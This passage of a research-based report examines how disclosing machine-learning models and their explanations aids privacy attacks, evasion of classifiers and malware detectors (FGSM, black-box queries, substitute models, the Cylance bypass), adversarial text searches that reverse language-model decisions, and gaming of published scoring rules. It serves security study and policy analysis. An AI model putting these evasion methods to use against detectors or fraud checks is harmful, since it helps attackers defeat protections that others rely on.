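Duddu and Boutet then removed race and sex from the inputs and let the attacker submit a person's other details. The F1 scores fell to 0.83 and 0.77, while the attack that used only predictions averaged 0.83 and 0.79. They describe explanations as the stronger source of information, but these averages don't support that claim for models that leave out race and sex. High F1 scores can also be misleading. About 86% of the people in the census data are white, so guessing that everyone is white would score about 0.92, close to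 the attack's scores of 0.92 to 0.94.

### Differential privacy and noise

Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that the probability of any result is almost the same whether or not the data includes a particular person's record. A number called ε limits the difference. Including the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

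Pawelczyk and colleagues proved what this guarantees for counterfactuals. If the method that generates them has differential privacy, the accuracy of any membership attack, averaged over members and non-members, is at most

½ + (1 − e^−ε)/2

With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 55%, close to guessing. With an ε of 1, it is 82%, so an attack could still succeed.

A company can also add the randomness during training. Any explanation it computes from the resulting model alone has the same guarantee. But the guarantee protects only people in the training data, so it doesn't help an applicant whose letter leaks.

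Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy. A model that predicted credit card defaults was 75% accurate without differential privacy. Its accuracy fell to 69% with an ε of about 5, 63% with about 1, and 38% with about 0.01. On the other three datasets, accuracy fell by between 6 and 12 percentage points.

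Allana and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, and found little change. But even a faithful explanation is of little use to a customer if the model is wrong more than half the time. However, Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found differentially private training could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that this training may also move the decision boundary, so that refused applicants have to change more to get approved.

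Differentially private training did not reliably stop an attacker from guessing sensitive attributes. In Allana and colleagues' tests, it made the attack less successful in 44% of cases and more successful in the others. Adding noise directly to the explanations worked better, reducing the attack's success in 93% of cases and by as much as 49%. The noise did not affect the model's accuracy, and faithfulness again stayed mostly stable. Surprisingly, noise strong enough to hide a person's sex hardly changed the faithfulness scores, which may not capture what makes an explanation useful to people. An attacker who can request several explanations of the same decision may be able to average out the noise.

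*DeepLeak*, a study by Oksuz and colleagues, reports more encouraging results for membership inference. Limiting extreme values, hiding parts of explanations and adding noise reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

### From experiments to deployed systems

Average results can hide serious harm to a few people. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attack's average accuracy would look harmless if it identified 1% of the training records with near certainty and guessed the rest. They therefore ask researchers to report how many members (records used in training) an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members. This measure can also make a seemingly strong attack look weaker. Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers had an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 in one set of tests, but it found only 2.2% to 3.7% of members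 when it wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand.

Experiments often use equal numbers of people who are in the training data and people who are not, but most of the public is not in any particular training set. Suppose an attacker had the records of a million people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues' best attack would correctly identify about 510 of them but wrongly flag 9,900 others, so only about one in twenty of the people flagged would have been in the training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by picking out especially vulnerable records before attacking. Oksuz and colleagues accept that such attacks can be a real threat, but want these studies to state how few people the attack covers.

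The experiments also cover a narrow range of systems. Most use tables of personal data or small images, and there is much less research on audio or on language models, whose reasoning traces can reveal secrets in other ways. Many of the tables are small. Babaei and colleagues' attack did little better than guessing on the largest one, so a lender with millions of customers and a few dozen facts about each is probably at less risk from membership inference than a hospital with thousands of facts about each of a few thousand patients. But more training data would not protect an applicant whose explanation leaks.

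## How knowing a model helps someone deceive it

An attacker who attempts evasion wants the model to make a wrong decision, whereas copying a model or extracting data from it leaves its decisions unchanged. He does this by changing the input, and he usually has to keep the change small, because people may notice a large one and a malicious program may stop working if he alters it too much. If he knows the model, he can work out which small change will have the largest effect on its decision.

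### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each feature by at most e. To raise a linear score as far as possible, he raises every feature that has a positive weight and lowers every feature that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For the bank's model, this is 3.5e. If e is 0.1, which means a change of $1,000 in income, $1,000 in debt and about five weeks in the job, the score rises by 0.35. An attacker who chose each direction at random would typically shift the score by 0.23, up or down. Knowing the weights gives him little advantage here, and without them he could try all eight combinations of directions.

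In a model that judges images of 10,000 pixels, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the best-aimed change of e per pixel shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × e, or 100e. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the shift is about √10,000 × 0.01 × e, or e. An attacker who knows the weights is therefore a hundred times as effective as one who changes each pixel by the same amount at random. With a million pixels and weights of equal size, he would be a thousand times as effective. This is why someone can fool an image classifier with changes too small to see.

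For a neural network, an attacker can use the gradient in place of a linear model's weights, because the gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a well-known attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, changes each pixel's value by a small amount, e, in the direction the gradient indicates. The attacker needs only the sign of each number in the gradient, not its size.

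### Finding the direction through queries

An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time and watching the score. This takes two queries for each number in the input. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

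An attacker needs far fewer queries if they change all the pixels at once in a random pattern, record the effect on the score, and combine the results of many such patterns. The estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs to change most of the important pixels in the right direction. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that one method of this kind reduced the number of queries by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It also describes attacks that estimate a direction from the model's decisions, without its scores.

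Estimating only the signs of the gradient also reduces the number of queries needed. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) presents a method guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM with a number of queries proportional to the number of features. In tests it often needed only a fraction of that number. *Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients and instead searches at random for input changes that fool the model. It needed far fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks and succeeded more often. It can also expose models whose only defence is to hide their gradients.

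Attackers can search in the same way for text that misleads a language model. *FlipJev* (2026) tested systems that use a language model to make decisions, such as answering a question about an email. The attack added text and used the system's answers to improve it. It reversed the answer in 11 of 28 searches on emails, after a median of 1,287 queries. On other datasets, most successes also came after more than 1,000 queries, so a limit of 1,000 would have prevented most of them. But without a limit, 2,000 queries took only about two minutes, and the success rate was still rising when the searches stopped.

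### What an explanation adds

Much of a random pattern falls on pixels that hardly affect the decision. An explanation that highlights the important pixels lets the attacker concentrate on those. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) treats explanations as a side channel, a route by which a system unintentionally gives away information. It presents a black-box evasion attack that uses them to guide its queries.

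Quan and colleagues needed only a tenth as many queries when they had a gradient-based explanation. They attributed this to lower variance in the estimated gradient, meaning the estimates scattered less around the true value. The reduction could make an attack possible when a service limits queries. If the limit were 1,000, an attack that needed 5,000 would fail, but the same attack with explanations might need only 500.

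The same research project developed a defence based on differential privacy. DAIS's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, a summary for military readers, reports that the defence can reduce the attacker's advantage while keeping the explanations faithful to the model. The summary rates the work at readiness level 3, which usually means an experimental proof of concept.

Explanations can also show an attacker which changes are counterproductive. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) examined successful attacks on malware and image classifiers. On average, 36% of the changes to individual features had pushed the model towards the correct answer. An attacker who knew which changes these were could reverse them or leave them out.

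*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) used SHAP values to decide how much to change each pixel. This made the model misclassify 73% of images, compared with 52% for FGSM. But FGSM already uses inside knowledge, the model's gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the explanation contributes. The experiment also used different scales for the two attacks' limits, 50 for one and 0.2 for the other, which makes it hard to tell whether they changed the images equally.

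### Practising on a substitute

An attacker can also prepare his input on a substitute model and hope the input fools the target too. He might extract the substitute from the target, train it on similar data, or download a public model that does the same job. He then has white-box access to the substitute and needs to contact the target only once, to submit the finished input.

The substitute doesn't have to be a close copy. In the example with 10,000 pixels, suppose the signs of the substitute's weights match the target's for only 60% of the pixels. Then 6,000 changes push the target's score the right way and 4,000 push it the wrong way, for a total shift of 20e. This is a fifth of the shift the attacker could get with the real weights, but twenty times what he could expect from random changes.

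Explanations computed from the substitute model can also help an attacker. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024), attacks based on better explanations of the substitute transferred to the target model more often. Replacing plain gradients with integrated gradients, which combine the gradients at many points between a blank image and the real one, raised the success rate by 8.3% on average.

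Attacks developed on a substitute model transfer less well to a very different kind of model. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) attributes the low success of earlier black-box attacks on intrusion detectors to weak transfer between models, such as between neural networks and models built from decision trees. Knowing which kind of model a company uses could therefore help an attacker choose a similar substitute.

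### Does hiding a defence help?

Many companies announce that they have hardened their models against evasion, for instance by training them on doctored inputs. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the comparison of 181 models described in the first section, Lucas Fenaux, Christopher Srinivasa and Florian Kerschbaum studied whether this announcement helps attackers. They used nine attacks to prepare images on 18 substitute models, then tried the images on 163 target models. The attacks could change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

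The table gives the average share of images that the targets misclassified.

| Images | Target model | No attack | Ordinary substitute | Hardened substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers could benefit from matching the target without knowing how the defender had hardened it. The hardened substitutes varied widely in how well they resisted attacks, but this had no consistent effect on how well the doctored images transferred.

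The results also show that earlier tests understated the risk, because researchers had usually measured these attacks with ordinary substitutes only. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack using an ordinary substitute added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of hardened models, while the strongest using a hardened substitute added 17.2 points. Even so, defenders gained far more protection from hardening than they lost when the attacker used a hardened substitute.

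Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to estimate the cost of disclosure. In one game, the attacker and the defender choose their models without knowing each other's choice. In the other, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. These are the error rates for one of the nine attacks on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
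| Hardened substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces a hardened model, the attacker uses a hardened substitute and the error rate is 36.4%. If the defender can keep the choice secret, the best strategy is to use an ordinary model at random 21.5% of the time. The attacker then can't always match the defender's model, and the expected error rate falls to 36.1%. Disclosure therefore raises the expected error rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

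Disclosure had a similarly small effect for the other attacks. The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, disclosure lowered the defender's result by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that defenders would do better to keep their choice of defence secret and mix several defences, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. A sensible defender hardens the model most of the time, so an attacker could assume this without being told and usually be right. Secrecy also helps in these games only if the defender sometimes uses an unprotected model, which a company might struggle to justify after a successful attack. Mixing several good defences might make secrecy more valuable, but they did not test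 this. They also did not measure how much publishing a model's parameters would help attackers, who could then work on the model itself instead of a substitute.

### An email filter that revealed its scores

Proofpoint's email filter for companies added its spam scores to each message's header, a block of technical information that email programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had judged their mail. But some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the header attached, so senders could see the scores too.

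NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, describes how an attacker could use these scores to build a copy of the filter's model, study what the copy responded to, and write emails that would score better. Without the header, a sender would normally learn at most whether a message got through.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint pointed out that the exposed score was an intermediate result that did not directly determine whether a message was blocked, and that this part of the product detected spam, not viruses. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second, newer system that adapted to each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but frequent updates do make a stolen copy of the model go out of date sooner.

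Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on a check that rejects mail to nonexistent recipients before it reaches the servers that would return it. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective. Rejecting the mail early seems better, because it removes the easiest way for outsiders to get the scores and still lets customers see them.

### A malware detector on every customer's computer

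In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could make almost any malicious file look harmless to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product ran on customers' own computers, so every customer had a copy of the model. Cylance had encrypted it, but the product contained the key. A detailed log showed each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the safest, and patents and public talks revealed more about the design.

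The model examined about 7,000 features of each file. Many would have been hard to change, but others were easy to add without affecting what the program did. Skylight found that the model strongly favoured features typical of one video game, probably because Cylance had tried to stop it from flagging the game by mistake. Adding such features to a known hacking tool raised its score from −852 to 999.

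Skylight's staff already knew how to get malicious files past antivirus products, but each file had taken time and expertise. Knowing the model gave them one simple change that worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass". Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate.

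Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, which Loeb (2019) complained about in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance released a fix three days later. The fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition and said it had been unable to check the business edition.

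CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published method, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly let attackers find other methods. It advised companies not to rely on machine learning alone and to check files at several points, such as on the network and in email. Other security products are exposed too. TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* reports that they still store models, scoring thresholds and detection rules on customers' machines, where attackers can study them.

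### Explanations in security products

Security analysts want explanations of why a product raised an alarm so they can decide how to respond. Several recent studies examine what would happen if attackers saw the same explanations.

In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues trained a neural network to detect malicious network connections from their first ten packets, the small units in which networks send data. They used SHAP values for 100 malicious connections to find which of the 60 numbers describing a connection mattered most. Changing that one number made the detector misjudge 94 of 100 other malicious connections. When they instead changed up to three randomly chosen numbers, one at a time, they succeeded in 54% of cases.

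Ordinary tests did not reveal this weakness, because the detector identified malicious traffic almost perfectly in them, with an F1 score of 99.96%. The explanations revealed it and could have helped the defender fix it. But the attack might work less well outside the laboratory. The data came from a virtual test network, where most harmless traffic had a particular value for the crucial number and no malicious traffic did. The detector may therefore have learned a quirk of that network that would not exist in more varied traffic. The random changes also tended to succeed on the same few features, so an attacker with enough attempts could probably have found those features without explanations.

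Security data also restricts what an attacker can change. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, note that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so they are harder to manipulate effectively than pixels. An explanation can help an attacker by showing which few features are worth changing. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) describes attacks on tools that detect whether two compiled programs contain similar code. Using explanations to choose which instructions to target made the attacks more successful in almost every test, usually without more changes. In one exception, the guided attack inserted 152 instructions on average, compared with 83.5 for the unguided one.

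Withholding a product's explanations from outsiders does not rule out these attacks. Okada, Jmila and colleagues, in *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025), used a version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so an attacker with black-box access can calculate the explanations. They tested their altered attacks against several detectors in a real network, and report that the attacks had high evasion rates and remained harmful. Their earlier method, which required white-box access, had evaded detection in 95.7% of password-guessing attempts and in every case of one type of website attack. An operator that withholds explanations therefore also needs to limit how often outsiders can test its detector.

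## How people adapt when decision rules are published

Responding to a published lending rule takes almost no technical skill, unlike evading a malware detector, so far more people can do it. Some will game the rule, and others will improve what it is meant to measure.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine a school that considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because the number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can game the rule by filling an attic with unread books, which do nothing for the child's education. An exam, by contrast, may lead students to study and learn, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

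Many changes are harder to classify. A borrower who pays off a credit card to qualify for a loan really owes less. But if she plans to run up the same debt a month later, the lender has learned little about whether she will repay.

### A model of gaming

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game with two moves. The decision-maker first publishes a rule, which gives each person either 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Each person can then change their data from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Going from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so a rejected person makes the cheapest change that would get them accepted if

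c(x, y) < 2

and otherwise changes nothing. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who deserved it before anyone changed their data.

Suppose a lender scores applicants in points, and only those who truly have 10 or more will repay. An applicant gains 3 from approval, loses 1 for each point faked, and will fake points if that brings approval without a net loss. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 10, everyone who truly has 7 or more gets a loan.

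The lender can correct this by raising the bar to 13. Faking three points is then just barely worth it for an applicant who truly has 10, but faking four isn't worth it for one who has 9. The right people now get loans, but the applicant with 10 has to fake three points to get a loan she already deserved, and doing so cancels out the loan's value to her. An applicant with 11 who refuses to fake anything gets no loan.

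The higher bar also works only if faking costs everyone the same. Someone who can fake points at half the price can afford six of them, and gets a loan with a true score of 7. Someone who pays 2 per point can afford only one and needs a true score of 12, so no single bar is right for both.

Working out the best rule can be hard even for a computer. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the school's, where the cost of a change is the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally best, which no small adjustment would improve. No fast method can always find one unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same.

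Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, estimating how much income a spammer would lose by changing each part of a message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates were partly wrong.

The model evaluates every decision against the person's original data, so if a student studied hard and then passed an exam, it would count her pass as a mistake. It is therefore better suited to cases where people only appear to improve, such as by buying books they don't read, than to cases where they actually improve, such as by studying.

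### A field experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya base loan decisions partly on how people use their phones. They keep their rules secret, but that has not always protected them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a revised version of a paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, describes a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

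To measure gaming, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls they made. In the first weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see their normal behaviour. The researchers then paid people to change one behaviour at a time, with offers such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours.

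In the last stage, the app made predictions about people and paid them accordingly. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the participant had a high income. The researchers showed the rule behind the prediction to randomly chosen participants, telling them how much each call or text was worth and giving them a calculator for working out their earnings.

The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call a person made and 0.065 cents for each text they received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. People who had not seen the rule tended to guess wrong, making about 5 fewer calls a week than usual and sending about 12 more texts. People who had seen it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern also held across the other predictions. When people could see the rule,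 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38% when they could not.

The researchers also designed rules that allowed for gaming. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, in which case a person does best to change each behaviour by

reward ÷ cost

where the cost is a number estimated from the earlier payments. For texts sent, this gives 0.395 ÷ 0.035, or about 11 fewer texts a week. For calls, it gives 0.625 ÷ 0.480, or about one more.

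People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so a high score could mean either a high income or a talent for gaming. A lender could not correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score. The new rule for income therefore subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text sent, which made faking less worthwhile. It also counted evening texts instead of texts received, because evening texts were harder to manipulate.

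The table shows the app's typical error, in dollars, across all the characteristics it tried to predict. The error is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them.

| | Rule hidden | Rule revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule designed for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rules increased the error by 23%, while revealing rules designed to account for gaming increased it by only 9.3%, so more than half the damage from disclosure was avoidable. The new rules also did no worse than the standard ones when hidden, so a lender that intends to keep its rule secret could use one to limit the damage from a leak.

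These percentages may not apply to other systems. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in people's incomes, so the app made large errors even without gaming, and a more accurate rule would probably have lost more accuracy to gaming. Each challenge also lasted less than a week, while real borrowers have months to learn. On the other hand, the researchers had discussed ways of changing each behaviour with participants at enrolment, according to the 2020 version of the paper, which real lenders would not do.

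An organisation can estimate how much disclosing a decision rule would increase its error before disclosing it. Björkegren and colleagues used only the first stages of the experiment to predict that revealing the new rules would increase the error by 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. This is useful because an organisation can't make a rule secret again if disclosure goes badly.

The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. In simulations, about four rounds of retraining brought a standard rule close to the accuracy of one designed to account for gaming, but further rounds made it worse. Another option is to drop every feature that people can easily change, but this throws away useful information. For example, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors and among the easiest to manipulate.

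### When hiding a rule causes mistakes

People who can't see a rule may still try to work it out. In Germany, volunteers donated their own credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit scoring company. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when people respond to a guess about the rule instead of the rule itself. They define the price of opacity as

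err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the real rule and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the share of people the decision-maker misjudges when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, secrecy increases mistakes.

Either outcome is possible for the lender with the points system. As before, only applicants with 10 or more points deserve a loan, and each applicant can fake up to three points.

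| Real bar | What applicants believe | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (published) | 7 and above |
| 10 | 12 | 9 and above |
| 13 | 13 (published) | 10 and above |
| 13 | 12 | 13 and above |
| 13 | 14 | 11 and above |

Secrecy helps the lender if the bar is 10, which makes no allowance for gaming, because applicants with 7 or 8 points think they would have to fake too many and don't try. But if the lender has set the bar at 13 because it expects people to fake points, secrecy hurts it. Suppose applicants believe the bar is 12. Someone with a true score of 10 then fakes only two points and is refused. The lender turns away every qualified applicant with a true score below 13, even though their guess was wrong by only one point.

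Ghalme and colleagues proved that in this model, secrecy can change a person's result only from acceptance to rejection. Secrecy therefore improves decisions only if most of the additional people it rejects are unqualified. In their experiments on loan requests, secrecy could make decisions considerably less accurate, and it especially harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from.

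Publishing a decision rule can also benefit a company by changing what people work on. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, used a mathematical model of hiring to compare secret and published rules. Suppose an employer favours candidates who have a certain hobby, which is more common among good workers, and candidates who have taken a difficult course, which makes them better at the job. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone can claim the hobby, so it no longer helps identify good workers. But candidates also learn that the course counts, and those who take it become more productive. Wang and colleagues found that publishing could benefit the company under a broad range of conditions, and could even make its predictions more accurate.

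The candidates were not always better off, since they might have to work harder to get the same jobs. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers worked, the study left out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition. A company could therefore gain from better applicants and still lose its model to a rival.

### Which rules are easy to game

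The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game fewer systems than companies often suggest. They recommend looking at how closely the facts a rule uses are tied to what the rule is meant to measure, how easily people can change those facts, and whether changing them would lead to wrong decisions.

Some of the bank's three facts are easier for an applicant to manipulate than others. She can move debt into her brother's name for a few weeks, and the bank may not notice. Inflating her income is harder if the bank checks it with her employer or the tax office. She can add years in her job only by waiting, and by then she may really be a safer borrower. Publishing the weight for debt is therefore riskier than publishing the other two, and the bank could reduce that risk by checking whether applicants have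 recently moved debts.

Applicants who are told only that debt counts against them know what to improve. Publishing the exact weights would also let cheats work out how much debt to hide. But if the explanation is vague, honest applicants may improve slightly too little and be refused again, which is the problem that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, in which people adapt to a rule and its owner then changes it. Some countermoves harm honest people. To stop applicants from faking debts, a lender might switch to facts they can't change, such as their age or where they grew up. The new rule would be very hard to game, but a refused applicant would have no way to improve her chances, and the lender might be discriminating against her.

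Job interviews scored by AI are a difficult case because candidates can easily change how they present themselves. *From Opacity to Transparency* suggests that explaining the scoring could reduce candidates' stress but also encourage them to mislead the interviewer. An employer could disclose more about the skills it can test separately than about the phrases or facial expressions it would reward.

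### Twitter's published ranking code

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, hoped that volunteers would improve the code and that openness would settle suspicions of "shadow banning" (quietly limiting an account's reach), according to Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023).

The list of weights was the most useful information for anyone who wanted more reach. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a like counted for half as much as a retweet, a reply for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for as much as 75. A reader reporting the post had a weight of about −369, according to Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*. Each weight was multiplied by the probability that the reader would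 take that action, so a rise of one percentage point in the chance that a reader would report a post lowered its score by about 3.7 points, more than seven times what a like would have added if it were certain to happen.

Twitter held back the training code for most of its models that detect forbidden content because it feared people would use the code to game them. Arvind Narayanan, in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this a significant omission, since those models could quietly reduce a post's reach. He did not think the risk of gaming justified secrecy in principle, because a platform can detect gaming and adjust its ranking, but he said this would be harder for Twitter after it had let go of so many engineers.

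Three days after the release, a weakness in Twitter's ranking system was listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2023-29218. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218* explains that a group of accounts could lower someone's reputation score by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report them. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. Twitter replied that it had deliberately let these signals affect the ranking and that this was not a vulnerability, so GCVE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) marks the entry as disputed.

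The entry is weak evidence that publishing the code caused the attacks. It dates them to March and April 2023, but Twitter released the code at noon on March 31, so the March attacks must have happened before the release or within hours of it. People can also agree to block and report an enemy without reading any code. The release did show that coordinated blocking and reporting could work, and it let outsiders ask for a fix. Twitter could have reduced the problem without hiding its code, for instance by giving less weight to reports that arrive together from connected accounts.

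Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date. Social Media Today reports that he did not, although Narayanan noted one early change to the weights. When X released its new system in January 2026, Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) notes that the public code's history showed only two changes by the 15 May release. X may have merged earlier changes into one, but the history does not show monthly updates.

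X's new system is probably harder to game using published information. Hello AI describes how X replaced hundreds of hand-designed features with a single large model that learns from users' behaviour. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* notes that X withheld the weights and various thresholds and age limits. But these choices make it harder to check X for bias. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether releasing part of the code would bring clarity.

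People who want attention have found advice in the site's published code. Glitchwire tells them to start conversations, post when their followers are active, keep links out of their main posts, and consider paying for a subscription. Starting good conversations might improve the site, but paying for a subscription does not make a post any better. Users can learn much of this by watching which posts do well, so it is hard to say how much the published code affected their behaviour without comparing it before and after each release.

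### Fraud scores for benefit claimants

Some public bodies use a model to decide which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. They often refuse to explain the model, arguing that cheats would learn how to avoid detection. Freedom of information laws commonly have exemptions that allow such refusals.

There is good evidence that people game the rules for getting benefits. In Colombia, local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible for a programme, and manipulation then reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget (Camacho and Conover, cited in the 2020 version of the Kenya paper). There were also anecdotes of people hiding their possessions and borrowing and lending children. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

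But eligibility rules and fraud scores create different incentives. In Colombia, a false answer could get someone a benefit. A low fraud score only makes an investigation less likely, and someone committing fraud still has to get past the agency's other checks.

In 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two retired versions of the fraud score used by CNAF, France's family benefits agency. CNAF had refused to release the current version, saying its release would help fraudsters. The older versions gave people higher risk scores if they had a low income, were unemployed, lived in a poor area, or spent a large share of their income on rent.

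Knowing that a lower income raises the score would not help most cheats. Someone who hides income to claim more money raises her own score. To lower it, she would have to declare more income, and CNAF would then pay her less. Other features, such as how often a claimant logged in to the agency's website, would have been easier to exploit. CNAF could have withheld or dropped those features and published the rest.

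La Quadrature also pointed out that the model looked for overpayments in general, many of which resulted from honest mistakes. Claimants who knew which mistakes were common could avoid them, saving the agency money and sparing themselves a demand for repayment.

Rotterdam was more open about the system it had used from 2017 to 2021. It gave the code and other details to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, who also obtained the trained model. Their report, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), found that the model used 315 pieces of information about each claimant. Being a woman, having children, or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. Claimants had good reason to want to know this, but few could have changed these facts to escape an investigation.

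Neither case proves that disclosure is safe, because the published models were no longer in use and claimants had no reason to game them. An agency could test the risk by publishing part of a current model and investigating some claimants at random before and after. If fraud became more common among people with low risk scores, cheats would probably be learning to avoid detection.

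## Showing or hiding a language model's reasoning

A published decision rule is the same for everyone, but a language model can write a new explanation for each request. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text written before the answer. Suppose the bank gave its formula to a language model and asked about the refused applicant from the first section. The model might write that her income adds 4 points, her debts take away 3.9, her year in the job adds 0.5 and the constant takes away 1. That leaves −0.4, so the model would answer that the bank should refuse her.

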